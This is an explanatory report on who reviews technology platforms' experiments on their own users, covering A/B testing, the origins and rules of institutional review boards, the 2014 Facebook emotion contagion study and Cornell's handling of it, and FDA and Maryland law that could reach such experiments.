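# Who Oversees Technology Platforms' Research on Their Own Users

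## User experiments and the boards that review research

Companies that run online platforms routinely study their users. Their main tool is the user experiment, in which a company gives different users different versions of its service and compares what they do or feel. Social networks, search engines, dating sites and makers of AI chatbots run such experiments. In most cases no law requires anyone outside the company to look at the plan before the experiment starts.

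A university psychologist who wants to alter what 500 people read for a week to see how their mood changes normally needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. A company can make the same change for several million people with approval only from its own staff. Much of the argument about platform research starts from this difference.

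### How an A/B test works

The most common user experiment is the A/B test, in which a company assigns users at random to version A or version B. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such a test of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant for programmers. GitHub wanted to replace a set of three models with one without making Copilot's suggestions worse. It drew a small random share of the eligible users of VS Code, a code editor in which Copilot runs, and split them at random into equal groups. The control group kept the existing system, the treatment group got the single model, and everything else stayed the same. Because the assignment was random, the groups should differ on average only in the version they use, so a difference in results too large to be chance can be attributed to the version.

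The team chose its metrics before each test, which prevents anyone from choosing a metric afterwards because its result looks good. Most tests ran for at least seven days, and some for fourteen, to cover both weekdays and weekends. The team also checked that each group received its intended share of users, since a mismatch points to a fault in the assignment.

According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, a new feature usually goes to 0.1 percent of people at first. The company compares them with a control group on a long list of measures, such as what people click, how often they abandon a search and how long they take to choose a result. Engineers, search analysts, and legal and privacy specialists then review the data and approve or reject the launch. This review takes place after the experiment and determines whether everyone gets the feature, whereas an institutional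 review board decides beforehand whether an experiment may take place.

The choice of metric matters a good deal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Its standard case is a change to a ranking algorithm, the software that picks which posts a user sees and in what order. The company tracks clicks, likes, comments and return visits for seven days, then tries to use them to predict how many people will use the service daily in six months. Such measures of how much people use a service are called engagement metrics. For a chatbot, the change would be a tweak to the model or to its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's messages), and the prediction problem is similar.

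The experts thought short tests rarely get the direction of a long-term effect wrong, though they conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. In one of their counterexamples, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality controls, including the one against clickbait. These users were more active than the rest after a month but less active after two years. Engineers call such a group a holdout, because the company withholds changes that other users have received in order to measure their effect.

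### How many experiments

The figures below up to 2016 are public counts that Michelle Meyer, a scholar of research ethics, collected for her chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, edited by Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene (2018). The 2023 figure is Google's own, and the last two come from company sources that Sigerson and colleagues cite.

| Company | Experiments | Date of figure |
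|---|---|---|
| Google | 100 to 200 a day | 2011 |
| Bing | about 200 at once, with each user in about 15 | 2013 |
| Facebook | each user in about 10 at any time | 2015 |
| Google | over 10,000 a year | 2016 |
| Google Search | 16,871 a year on live traffic | 2023 |
| Meta | "hundreds of thousands" a year | 2024 |
| Microsoft | about 100,000 a year | 2025 |

The rows do not all count the same thing. A hundred new tests a day would make 36,500 a year, so the 2011 figure for Google may well refer to tests running on a given day. Google also reports more than 700,000 experiments for 2023, but in the vast majority of these, outside raters score search results. Only the live-traffic tests are experiments on ordinary users. Their number has grown. Search Engine Land reported 9,800 for 2016 in *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*.

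Other counts are similar. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), two engineers at Meta, describe thousands of experiments running at the same time in advertising alone. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. At 100,000 a year, a company starts about 400 every working day, more than any committee could discuss individually.

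### Where review boards came from

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began a study of untreated syphilis. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. Researchers did not obtain informed consent, meaning agreement to take part after hearing what the study involves. They told the men that they were treating "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and offered free examinations, meals and burial insurance. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press story led the government to appoint a panel, which found the study "ethically unjustified".

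President Nixon signed the National Research Act on July 12, 1974. The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* describes the Act as a direct response to the Tuskegee syphilis study and notes that it passed 72 to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, the historian Zachary Schrag traces institutional review boards (IRBs) to the rapid growth of medical research after the Second World War. In his account, regulators then imposed this medical safeguard on the social sciences without defining the problem or looking at alternatives. His criticism is also relevant to platforms, because having IRBs review A/B tests would extend the same safeguard to another field.

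Congress made review a condition of federal funding. In its later form, which the National Cancer Institute reprints in *Part H*, the provision requires any body that applies for federal health funds for research on people to show that it has set up an IRB. The Act also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind the review. The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services publishes in full as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles.

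Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it calls for informed consent, which the commission broke down into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers may keep part of a study's design from subjects only if the study cannot work otherwise, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and they have a plan to tell subjects afterwards where appropriate.

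Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, maximize benefits, and minimize harms. A reviewer applies it by weighing a study's risks against its likely benefits to the subjects and to society. The commission recognized that the principle can conflict with itself, because finding out what is harmful can expose people to harm.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission's American example was the Tuskegee syphilis study, which used poor rural Black men to study a disease that also affected other groups. Reviewers therefore ask why a study uses one group of people rather than another.

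The commission distinguished research from practice with medicine in mind. Its report describes practice as work done solely for the good of an individual patient or client, and research as work meant to produce generalizable knowledge. A test of which feed keeps people scrolling longest fits neither description well. In a footnote, the commission declined to set policy on "social experimentation" and left the matter to a successor body.

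According to UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, 16 federal agencies adopted a shared regulation in 1991, the Common Rule, which requires informed consent, IRB review and a written assurance of compliance from the institution. Regulators who revised it in 2017 considered extending it to clinical trials without federal funding but decided against it. Universities go further than the rule requires. Meyer writes that virtually every academic and nonprofit research institute requires IRB review of all its research on people under its own policy. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* lets the university's board adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency supports or regulates. So the psychologist with 500 readers is often bound by a university's policy rather than a statute, and a company could adopt a similar policy.

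### Who sits on a board and what it can do

The Common Rule requires a review board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, according to the current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. At least one member must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no affiliation with the institution, either personally or through immediate family. A board of five may therefore include four of the institution's own employees. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may provide information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

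The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. It decides by majority at a meeting where most members are present, including someone from outside the sciences. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one without it. A dean who wants the grant money therefore cannot overrule a refusal, even though the board is made up largely of colleagues.

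Some studies qualify for a quicker review by the board's chair or one experienced member alone. They must fall within a published list of categories and carry no more than minimal risk. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A single reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject it. When a study needs the full board, members review it again at least once a year until little but data analysis remains. The board may send an observer, and it can suspend or end a study that breaks its conditions or is associated with unexpected serious harm.

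The criteria for approval closely follow the Belmont principles. The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the choice of subjects is fair. The researchers must seek and document consent unless the rule allows a waiver. Where appropriate, they must also monitor the data for signs of harm and protect privacy. Studies of children and others vulnerable to pressure need additional safeguards.

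Under the eCFR text, a board weighing a study's risks should also leave aside the long-range effects of applying what the study teaches, such as effects on public policy. A board that followed this to the letter would consider what a week's trial of a new feed does to the 0.1 percent of users who receive it, but not what the feed does to everyone else after release. This would matter greatly on a platform, because for many product tests the larger exposure comes after release.

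### Three kinds of company research

Companies experiment on users for quite different reasons, and the case for review depends on the reason, though people often treat all company research alike in public debate.

Most of this research, according to Meyer, is product testing, meant to develop a product or to make an existing one better or more profitable. Meyer defends much of this work. She argues that random assignment is normally unfair only when there is good evidence beforehand that one version is worse for people, and that removing a choice normally wrongs them only when they had a right to that choice outside the experiment. The defence seems sound for something like the Copilot tests. GitHub could have switched every user to the new model without asking, and trying it on a few first was, if anything, more cautious.

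It works less well for some other tests. Sigerson and colleagues recount that Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately made its results less relevant for some users, so the experimenters knew which version was worse. These users spent more effort rewording their searches, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Meyer's own hard case is a well-designed product test by the casino company Caesars, which put two sets of otherwise identical slot machines on the floor, one keeping 5 percent of the money players put in and the other 7 percent. Players used both equally and lost more on the second, so the company adopted 7 percent in all its casinos.

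Studies of users' wellbeing ask how people feel or fare, which engagement metrics capture poorly. Meyer explains why by distinguishing what people want from what they want to want. Someone on a diet may take a second helping of cake and wish they had not, but a count of helpings would not record the regret. Similarly, time spent on a social network is a poor measure of whether the network is good for its users. Wellbeing studies also carry a risk, since a company may have to expose some users to something it suspects is harmful. But without such studies it would go on exposing everyone, so reviewers who refused them all would leave users worse protected.

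Studies meant for publication aim to produce knowledge that others can use. In Meyer's view, companies run them partly because the best data scientists want to publish, and partly because some effects are so small that only a very large platform has enough users to detect them. Users bear the risks, while the benefits go mostly to society at large. University research addresses this mismatch through risk review and consent. Because of it, these studies are the closest of any that companies run to the work for which Congress required IRBs.

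An experiment can belong to more than one kind. The Copilot team published the results of a product test. Facebook varied the positive and negative posts in users' feeds for its emotion study, which appeared in an academic journal in 2014. That study concerned both the product and users' moods, and it also added to social psychology. The Facebook holdout is harder to classify. Nominally, it measured the value of a set of ranking rules, but the people in it went without protection from clickbait, some for two years, and the company recorded the early results in an internal document.

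## Deciding whether the US research rule applies

The Common Rule applies to an experiment only if the federal government funds or regulates the work, or the institution has promised to follow the rule regardless. The work must also be "research" in the rule's sense, involve "human subjects", and not fall into an exempt category, and the institution must be "engaged" in it. Staff in a university's research office check these conditions in roughly this order. Most company experiments don't meet the first condition, so the others don't need to be checked.

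| Question | Where to look | Answer that ends the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding or regulation, or a promise? | 45 CFR 46.101(a), 46.103; university policy | No |
| Research? | 46.102(l) | No |
| Human subjects? | 46.102(e) | No |
| Exempt? | 46.104 | Yes, though some categories need a limited review |
| Engaged? | 46.103(a) and federal guidance of 2008 | No, but only for that institution |

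### Federal money or a promise

Section 46.101(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations applies the rule to research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports (usually through a grant or contract) or otherwise regulates, provided the agency has adopted the rule. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, an article on research by amateurs, explains that a study without public money can also fall under federal research rules if its data will support a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Environmental Protection Agency regulates. A company that runs a study to win FDA clearance for a medical app would therefore normally need a review board, but a company testing a news feed would not.

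The rule can apply to businesses, because it defines an institution as any public or private entity. If a social network took a federal grant for a non-exempt study of how its users sleep, it would have to give the agency a written assurance of compliance and certify that an IRB had approved the study. The grant would not bring the company's other experiments under the rule, because these requirements apply only to the supported research.

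The other way the rule can apply is through a promise to follow it, as when a university's policy sends privately funded studies to its review board too. The rule then binds studies that receive no federal money, so "the rule applies" can mean different things. Michelle Meyer's *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020) examines what people may mean by the phrase, using health research on mobile phones as the example.

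The US research rule does not apply to most platform experiments, because the company pays for the test out of its revenue, seeks no approval from a product regulator and has promised nobody that it will follow the rule. Such a study is "not covered", though people often call it "exempt". An exempt study is one that the rule covers but excuses because it meets a list of conditions, which can include the subjects' agreement. A study that is not covered has not had to meet any conditions, and it may be trivial or dangerous.

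"Not covered" also means only that this one rule does not apply. Section 46.101 leaves state and foreign law untouched, so the experiment may still be subject to a state research statute or a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

### Research on human subjects

The remaining questions matter when a university joins a company's study or a company voluntarily follows the rule. Their answers also show what would happen if Congress removed the funding condition.

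The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. An A/B test is systematic, but whether it is meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge depends on its design. GitHub tested a single Copilot model against three to make a decision about one product, although the team later published the test. Work that meets the definition counts as research even if the company calls the program something else. The rule also lists activities that it deems not to be research, including journalism, public health surveillance and criminal investigation. Product testing is not on the list, so an A/B test falls outside the definition only if it is not designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge.

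This definition awkwardly depends on what the experimenter hopes to learn, not on what happens to the subjects. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users, the test could count as product work if the company only wanted to learn how much relevant results were worth. The same test would count as research if it were designed to contribute to the psychology of trust.

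A person becomes a human subject when an investigator either obtains information about them through intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses private information that identifies them. Intervention includes manipulating the subject's environment for research purposes. Reordering users' feeds seems a clear case, as does having a chatbot answer half its users in a warmer tone.

Someone who changes what people read and records how they react has human subjects under the first test, even if the records are anonymous. Companies often respond to criticism of an experiment by pointing out that the analysts saw no names, but that addresses only the second test. Anonymity does help researchers who join later and receive a file in which nobody is identifiable.

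### The exemption for harmless behavioral experiments

Section 46.104 lists eight exempt categories, including many surveys, observation of public behavior, and the reuse of existing records when the researcher cannot tell whose they are. The category that seems best suited to online experiments, added in the 2017 revision, covers "benign behavioral interventions". The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions, and deciding how to split a small sum of cash with someone else.

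Suppose a platform hides some friends' posts from a group of users for a week, without telling them, and measures how they respond. The test would have to meet several conditions to qualify for the exemption.

The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, with no significant lasting harm likely, and the researcher must have no reason to expect subjects to find it offensive or embarrassing. Showing users fewer posts for a week might meet these conditions. But after the public reaction to Facebook's emotion study in 2014, a researcher could hardly claim to have no reason to expect offense.

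The subjects must be adults. Many platforms admit teenagers, and the separate federal protections for children in research do not allow this exemption, so the platform would have to screen minors out.

The information must come from the subjects' spoken or written responses, data they enter, or audio or video recording. Answers to a pop-up question easily fit these categories, but the clicks and scrolling time that most tests measure do not fit them well. The data must also meet one of three privacy conditions: nobody can readily identify the subjects, disclosure would not harm them, or an IRB has done a limited review of the confidentiality arrangements.

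The covert test most clearly fails the exemption's requirement that subjects agree beforehand to both the intervention and the collection of information. Whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent is disputed, but a further clause in the exemption makes those terms hard to rely on here. If the research deceives subjects about its nature or purpose, they must have authorized the deception in advance, after being told that they would be unaware of the truth or misled about it. A general line in a privacy policy about using data for research does not give users this notice.

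A study that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still go ahead if an IRB approves it, and the IRB can waive consent under a separate set of conditions. Oddly, a university researcher who wants to skip full review must first ask people's permission, while a company outside the rule doesn't have to ask anyone.

### When an institution is "engaged"

When several institutions work on one study, some may not need a review board. The 2008 *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains how to tell which ones do. HHS last reviewed the guidance in June 2026 and still regards it as reflecting its general thinking. The guidance is not binding and covers only research that HHS conducts or supports.

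An institution is generally engaged in research when its employees or agents, for a study, obtain data about the subjects by intervening or interacting with them, obtain private information that identifies them, or obtain their informed consent. HHS counts manipulating the environment as intervention, such as by presenting sensory stimuli or orchestrating social interactions. Under that description, a company that filters a feed for an experiment is engaged in the research.

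The department also lists activities that do not make an institution engaged in the research. These include releasing identifiable records to another institution's investigators, receiving coded records if an agreement or similar barrier keeps the key from the recipients, and writing a paper about the study.

Designing the experiment is on neither list, nor is it one of the three things that generally engage an institution. A professor can apparently help plan an experiment, interpret the results and write them up without engaging the university, as long as the company carries out the intervention and shares no identifiable information. But HHS warns that the answer depends on the facts and that its list of scenarios is incomplete, so an IRB could still decide otherwise.

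Treating a university as not engaged does little harm in federally supported research. HHS says at least one institution must be engaged in every such project, so if the university is not, another institution bound by the same regulations must be. When a company pays for everything, the only engaged institution may be the company, which the rule does not bind. Engagement was a way to divide responsibility among institutions that all answered to HHS, and it works poorly when one institution does not.

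### The Facebook emotion study

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the ranked stream of friends' posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) reported the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the experiment. They wanted to know whether emotions spread through a network when people merely read each other's posts.

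The team ran two experiments side by side from January 11 to 18. In one, Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from users' feeds, and in the other it withheld some containing negative words. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it had at least one word of that kind. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Omitted posts stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote them and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed. Direct messages were not part of either experiment.

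Each experiment had its own control group, for whom Facebook removed a comparable share of posts at random. The experiments needed separate control groups because 46.8 percent of posts contained positive words and only 22.4 percent contained negative ones, so targeting positive posts removed about twice as many posts from the feed. Roughly 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers measured what share of their words were positive or negative.

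The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand than their controls did. People who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per ten thousand. These differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. People also wrote 3.3 percent fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3 percent fewer when it withheld negative ones.

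Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They estimated that an effect size of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The argument is fair, but it also weakens one defense of the experiment, since a harm to users is not negligible just because each person's share is small.

There is also some doubt about what the study measured, since a post reading "not happy today" contains a positive word. Robinson Meyer's Atlantic article, *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, quotes the critic John Grohol, who thought the researchers put too much faith in their tools without discussing the limitations. The study gives good evidence that the feed slightly changed the words people used, but weaker evidence about their moods, because nobody asked them how they felt.

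### The five questions in this case

The study's funding does not seem to have brought it under the rule. Facebook told the Guardian that it had paid for the study entirely itself, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Facebook Denies Emotion Contagion Study Had Government and Military Ties* (2014), and both Facebook and Cornell denied that the Department of Defense had contributed. Federal money would have brought the whole experiment under the rule, and Cornell had to correct its press release about the source of the funding, as The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014) records. Facebook was also not seeking approval for a drug or a device. But two of the three authors had been at Cornell, which follows the federal regulations. Experts in Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, a report for research professionals, called that a gray area.

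There is a good case that the study was research. The paper describes it as one of the tests Facebook uses to tune its ranking, in this case to learn whether emotional posts are more engaging, but also as a test of a disputed theory in psychology, with a hypothesis taken from earlier studies. The study also involved human subjects, because Facebook manipulated what people read and recorded what they wrote. The paper stresses that software counted the words, so no researcher saw any text. This protected people's privacy, but Facebook had still intervened by changing what they read.

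No exemption fits well. The one for benign behavioral interventions did not exist in 2012, and the experiment would not qualify under today's version because nobody asked the users to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Its only stated condition for selection is that people viewed Facebook in English, and it does not mention age.

That leaves engagement. Facebook was engaged, but nothing required it to have a board. Everything then depended on Cornell.

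### Conflicting accounts of the review

On June 30, 2014, after the paper had caused a public outcry, Cornell explained why its IRB had not reviewed the study. The university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had access only to results, never to the data. Its IRB therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that no review was necessary. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium, compares Cornell's statement with the other accounts. According to Robinson Meyer, the experiment was over before anyone consulted the board.

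Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the journal, had heard a different account. She told one reporter that the authors had indicated that their university's IRB had approved the study. As she understood it, the board approved it because Facebook filters feeds all the time under its user agreement and the board regarded the data as a "pre-existing dataset". She told another reporter that this phrase came from the authors' revision letter. She added that Facebook seemed to have reviewed the study too, "in some unspecified way".

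The authors gave a third explanation when they prepared the paper for PNAS. They said the experiment fell outside Cornell's program for protecting research subjects because Facebook had run it "for internal purposes".

These accounts address different questions. "Internal purposes" concerns whether the work was research, or whose research it was. "Pre-existing dataset" suggests how the rule treats people who analyze old records. "Not directly engaged" concerns Cornell's part in an experiment on live users. A board weighs a study's risks before approving it, but not when it finds that no review is necessary. Fiske appears to have mistaken such a finding for an approval.

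The word "pre-existing" is the hardest to accept. The data existed when Hancock and Guillory began work on the results, but the two had helped to design the experiment that produced the data. Cornell's statement includes "initial discussions" in their role, and in August 2014 a university spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that their work had been limited to initial discussions and collaboration with Facebook and to analyzing the results. The paper's footnote on contributions goes further, crediting all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with performing it and analyzing the data.

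*The Upworthy Research Archive* is a public collection of 32,487 experiments run by the media site Upworthy. Cornell's board later found that the project fell outside US research regulations because the dataset held no information about individual people and Upworthy had run the tests years earlier without the researchers' involvement. The second reason could not have applied to the Facebook study.

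The journal's policy should have been a further check. PNAS required authors to have approval from their IRB, name the approving committee in the paper and confirm that participants had given informed consent. The paper named no committee. Fiske, who had chaired an IRB for a decade, decided that the journal should not second-guess the relevant board, but later regretted not insisting that the paper mention the approval. The journal relied on Cornell, and Cornell pointed to Facebook. Kramer has said that Facebook's review has "come a long way since then".

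On July 22, 2014, PNAS published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. Journals issue expressions of concern when they have doubts about a paper but do not withdraw it. Verma wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, that Facebook as a private company had no duty to do so, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The correction concerned Guillory, who was at Cornell during the experiment but was listed in the paper under her later employer in California.

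### Two readings of Cornell's decision

On one reading, which the rule's text strongly supports, Cornell followed the rule correctly. Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require its board to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, a news report on the university's statement. Facebook's staff carried out the intervention. Cornell's researchers received results but no data that identified anyone, and writing a paper does not make a university "engaged" in the research under the rule. If discussing an experiment with a company were enough to trigger review, universities would have to review many ordinary academic conversations.

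On the other reading, the collaboration bypassed the rule. A professor and a graduate student helped design an experiment on nearly 700,000 people that would have needed their board's review had they run it themselves. Instead, a company not covered by the rule ran it without anyone independent reviewing the plan first, and the professor and student co-authored the resulting paper in a leading journal.

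Both readings can be true, because the first concerns the rule's wording and the second its purpose. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone divided the work to avoid a review board, and Facebook's own engineers would have had to change the feed anyway. But dividing the work this way can avoid board review even if nobody intends it to, and others can now copy the arrangement on purpose.

Review might not have stopped the experiment. The commentary collected by The Laboratorium includes Michelle Meyer's post "How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment". If she is right, the lack of review mattered to users mainly because a board might have set conditions, such as excluding minors or telling people afterwards.

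### Extending the rule to private research

The 2017 revision was a natural occasion to close the gap, but after public comment the agencies dropped their 2015 proposal to extend the rule to clinical trials without federal funding. The definition of a clinical trial that they adopted includes any study that assigns people in advance to interventions and looks at behavioral outcomes related to health, so an experiment on mood might well qualify. But the proposal covered only institutions that already received federal money for other research on people, so it would not have reached Facebook even if the agencies had adopted it.

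Agencies can tighten the conditions attached to federal funding, but those conditions give them little power over a company that doesn't seek any. Extending the rule to research that companies fund themselves would almost certainly require a new statute.

Those who want a broader rule start from the conflict of interest. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* argues that investigators' interest in their own studies may keep them from seeing the ethical problems, and that they may lack the training to deal with them. The paper makes this point about amateurs, but it applies at least as well to a product team whose targets depend on the experiment. Supporters can also argue that the rule's current limits make no moral sense, since a user's exposure is the same whoever pays for the test.

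Private firms also vary in whether they voluntarily seek ethics review. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, an interview study of companies that try to detect illness from people's voices, found that two of eleven had sought no ethics review of their own. The founder of one did not know the IRB process. Three of the nine that obtained review used commercial or central boards. The sample is small, and health companies have more reason than social networks to seek review, so platforms could easily skip it more often.

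Opponents worry about secrecy. The bioethicist Eric Meslin told Relias Media that virtually every social platform was probably doing something similar, and that singling out Facebook could lead companies to hide such research. The rule's definition of research partly supports this concern. If Congress removed only the funding condition, a company could still avoid review by giving up any aim of contributing to general knowledge. The tests would continue, and the public would hear less about them. People learned of the emotion experiment because Facebook let its scientist publish it.

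A new law could avoid that by tying review to what a company does to its users, whether or not it plans to publish. It would then cover product tests, which are far too numerous for a board to review one by one. Opponents can also cite Schrag's complaint about stretching a medical safeguard to other fields, and Meyer's defense of most product testing. The disagreement is over whether anyone can easily separate the few risky experiments from the many routine ones, and the Common Rule offers little help with that.

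HHS is considering revising the Common Rule to reduce the burden on investigators, boards and institutions, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The statement mentions clearer terminology, wider exemptions for some low-risk research and easier handling of very small changes to approved studies, but it does not mention private research. The White House budget office published it with the government-wide regulatory agenda on July 3, 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026).

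HHS had not published the proposed rule by September 20, when the commentator Allison Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, attacked it as a gift to industry. Gill worries most about a planned change to the definition of "undue influence", the improper pressure that can make consent worthless. HHS argues that protection should concentrate on high-risk studies. The proposal would not directly affect platforms' self-funded experiments, because the current rule does not cover them. It could affect their university partners, since a wider exemption for low-risk research might let more joint studies go ahead without a full review.

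## Other laws that can reach a company's experiment

A platform that pays for its own experiment is outside the Common Rule, but other laws may still apply. Which ones apply depends on whether the company is testing a medical product, where its users live, what it has told them, what data it uses and, in the European Union, whether the experiment involves an AI system. Some of these laws are strict, but regulators have hardly ever enforced them against a user experiment, and no platform seems to have paid a penalty for one.

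### Medical device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for clinical investigations, which are experiments on people that test a drug, a medical device or another product the agency regulates. These rules require informed consent and IRB review no matter who funds the experiment. Whether they apply to a platform's experiment depends almost entirely on whether the feature being tested is a medical device.

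By statute, a device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify, but in 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA infers the maker's intention largely from labels, advertising and public statements.

Suppose a chatbot company builds a feature that leads users through breathing exercises and helps them question gloomy thoughts. If the company promotes it as a way to unwind after work, it is probably a wellness product, and the company can run an A/B test without asking anyone. If it is promoted as a treatment for depression, the same feature is a medical device. An IRB would have to approve the test beforehand, and so would the FDA if the study posed a significant risk. Since January 2024, the FDA's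 rules have allowed an IRB to waive consent for minimal-risk studies, so users might still not know about the test.

A feature that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk is harder to classify. The company could call it a safety measure, but flagging people as likely to harm themselves is close to diagnosing them.

Facebook's emotion study fell outside the FDA's device rules because a news feed is not a device. Relias Media gave as one reason that the company did not plan to apply for approval of a drug or device, but the device rules cover studies of a device's safety or effectiveness even if the company never seeks approval. A company can also easily avoid the rules by making modest claims about a feature, even if depressed users do the same exercises with it. The FDA does not appear to have used these rules against a platform's user experiment.

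### Maryland's research statute

In 2002, Maryland extended the federal research rule to research without federal funding. The statute, reprinted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, regardless of any provision that limits those regulations to certain research. It uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject."

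In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002), J. Joseph Curran, explained that the bill covered research left out by the federal funding condition. He wrote that it kept the federal exemptions, but that researchers needed a reasonable process for deciding whether a study was exempt, and that federal guidance advised against letting investigators decide this for themselves. The special federal protections for children would also apply regardless of who funded the research, which matters to any platform that admits teenagers.

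On paper, Maryland already has the wider rule that critics of the Common Rule want. It would also address what Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids review by handing enough of a study to an unregulated company. In Maryland, the company would also need to have its research reviewed.

James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, tried in 2014 to have the statute applied to Facebook, for the emotion study, and to the dating site OkCupid, which had admitted testing its matching algorithm by lying to users about how compatible they were. The statute lets anyone ask for the minutes of an IRB's meetings, so Grimmelmann asked both companies for theirs. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reports that Facebook refused and OkCupid did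 not reply, which he took as an admission that neither had an IRB. That September the two professors sent a ten-page letter to the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler. According to MediaPost, they argued that the companies should have described their experiments to the subjects, disclosed the risks and let people opt out.

Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances". Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) defended the company at more length. It argued that Facebook only wanted to improve its service, not to produce generalizable knowledge, as the federal definition of research requires. It also argued that if Grimmelmann were right, a website that rotated two headlines or a company that ran a cola taste test would need an IRB.

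These two points don't fit together well, because Maryland borrowed the federal definition, and the condition about generalizable knowledge that Techdirt uses to defend Facebook also protects the headline and the taste test. The statute is much more likely to cover the emotion study than either of those, since the study also tested a theory in psychology. OkCupid's test looks more like product work, and the case against it was weaker. Schroeder (2016) treats product testing as an exception in the statute in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, a law student's note on the affair. The text has no such exception, so a company would have to argue that its test falls outside the definition.

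Facebook could also have argued that it conducted the research in California, although some of its 689,003 subjects almost certainly lived in Maryland. Or it could have challenged the statute as unconstitutional. Curran had approved the bill as constitutional, but the textbook *Bit by Bit* notes that some scholars disagree. The likely grounds are that one state may not regulate business nationwide, and that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech. No court seems to have ruled on either point as it applies to this statute.

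Gansler said he would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. He also said they had already stopped. He left office in January 2015, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

The statute allows the attorney general to seek a court order "to prevent" unlawful research but sets no fine, so it was poorly suited to an experiment that ended in 2012. The attorney general also cannot sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. In a letter of May 17, 2002, the Maryland Attorney General's office promised to pass complaints about breaches of the federal regulations to the federal research office and to defer to it if it took up the matter. Grimmelmann and Henry had already written to the federal office about Cornell in July, so a federal decision not to investigate might have made it harder for Maryland to act.

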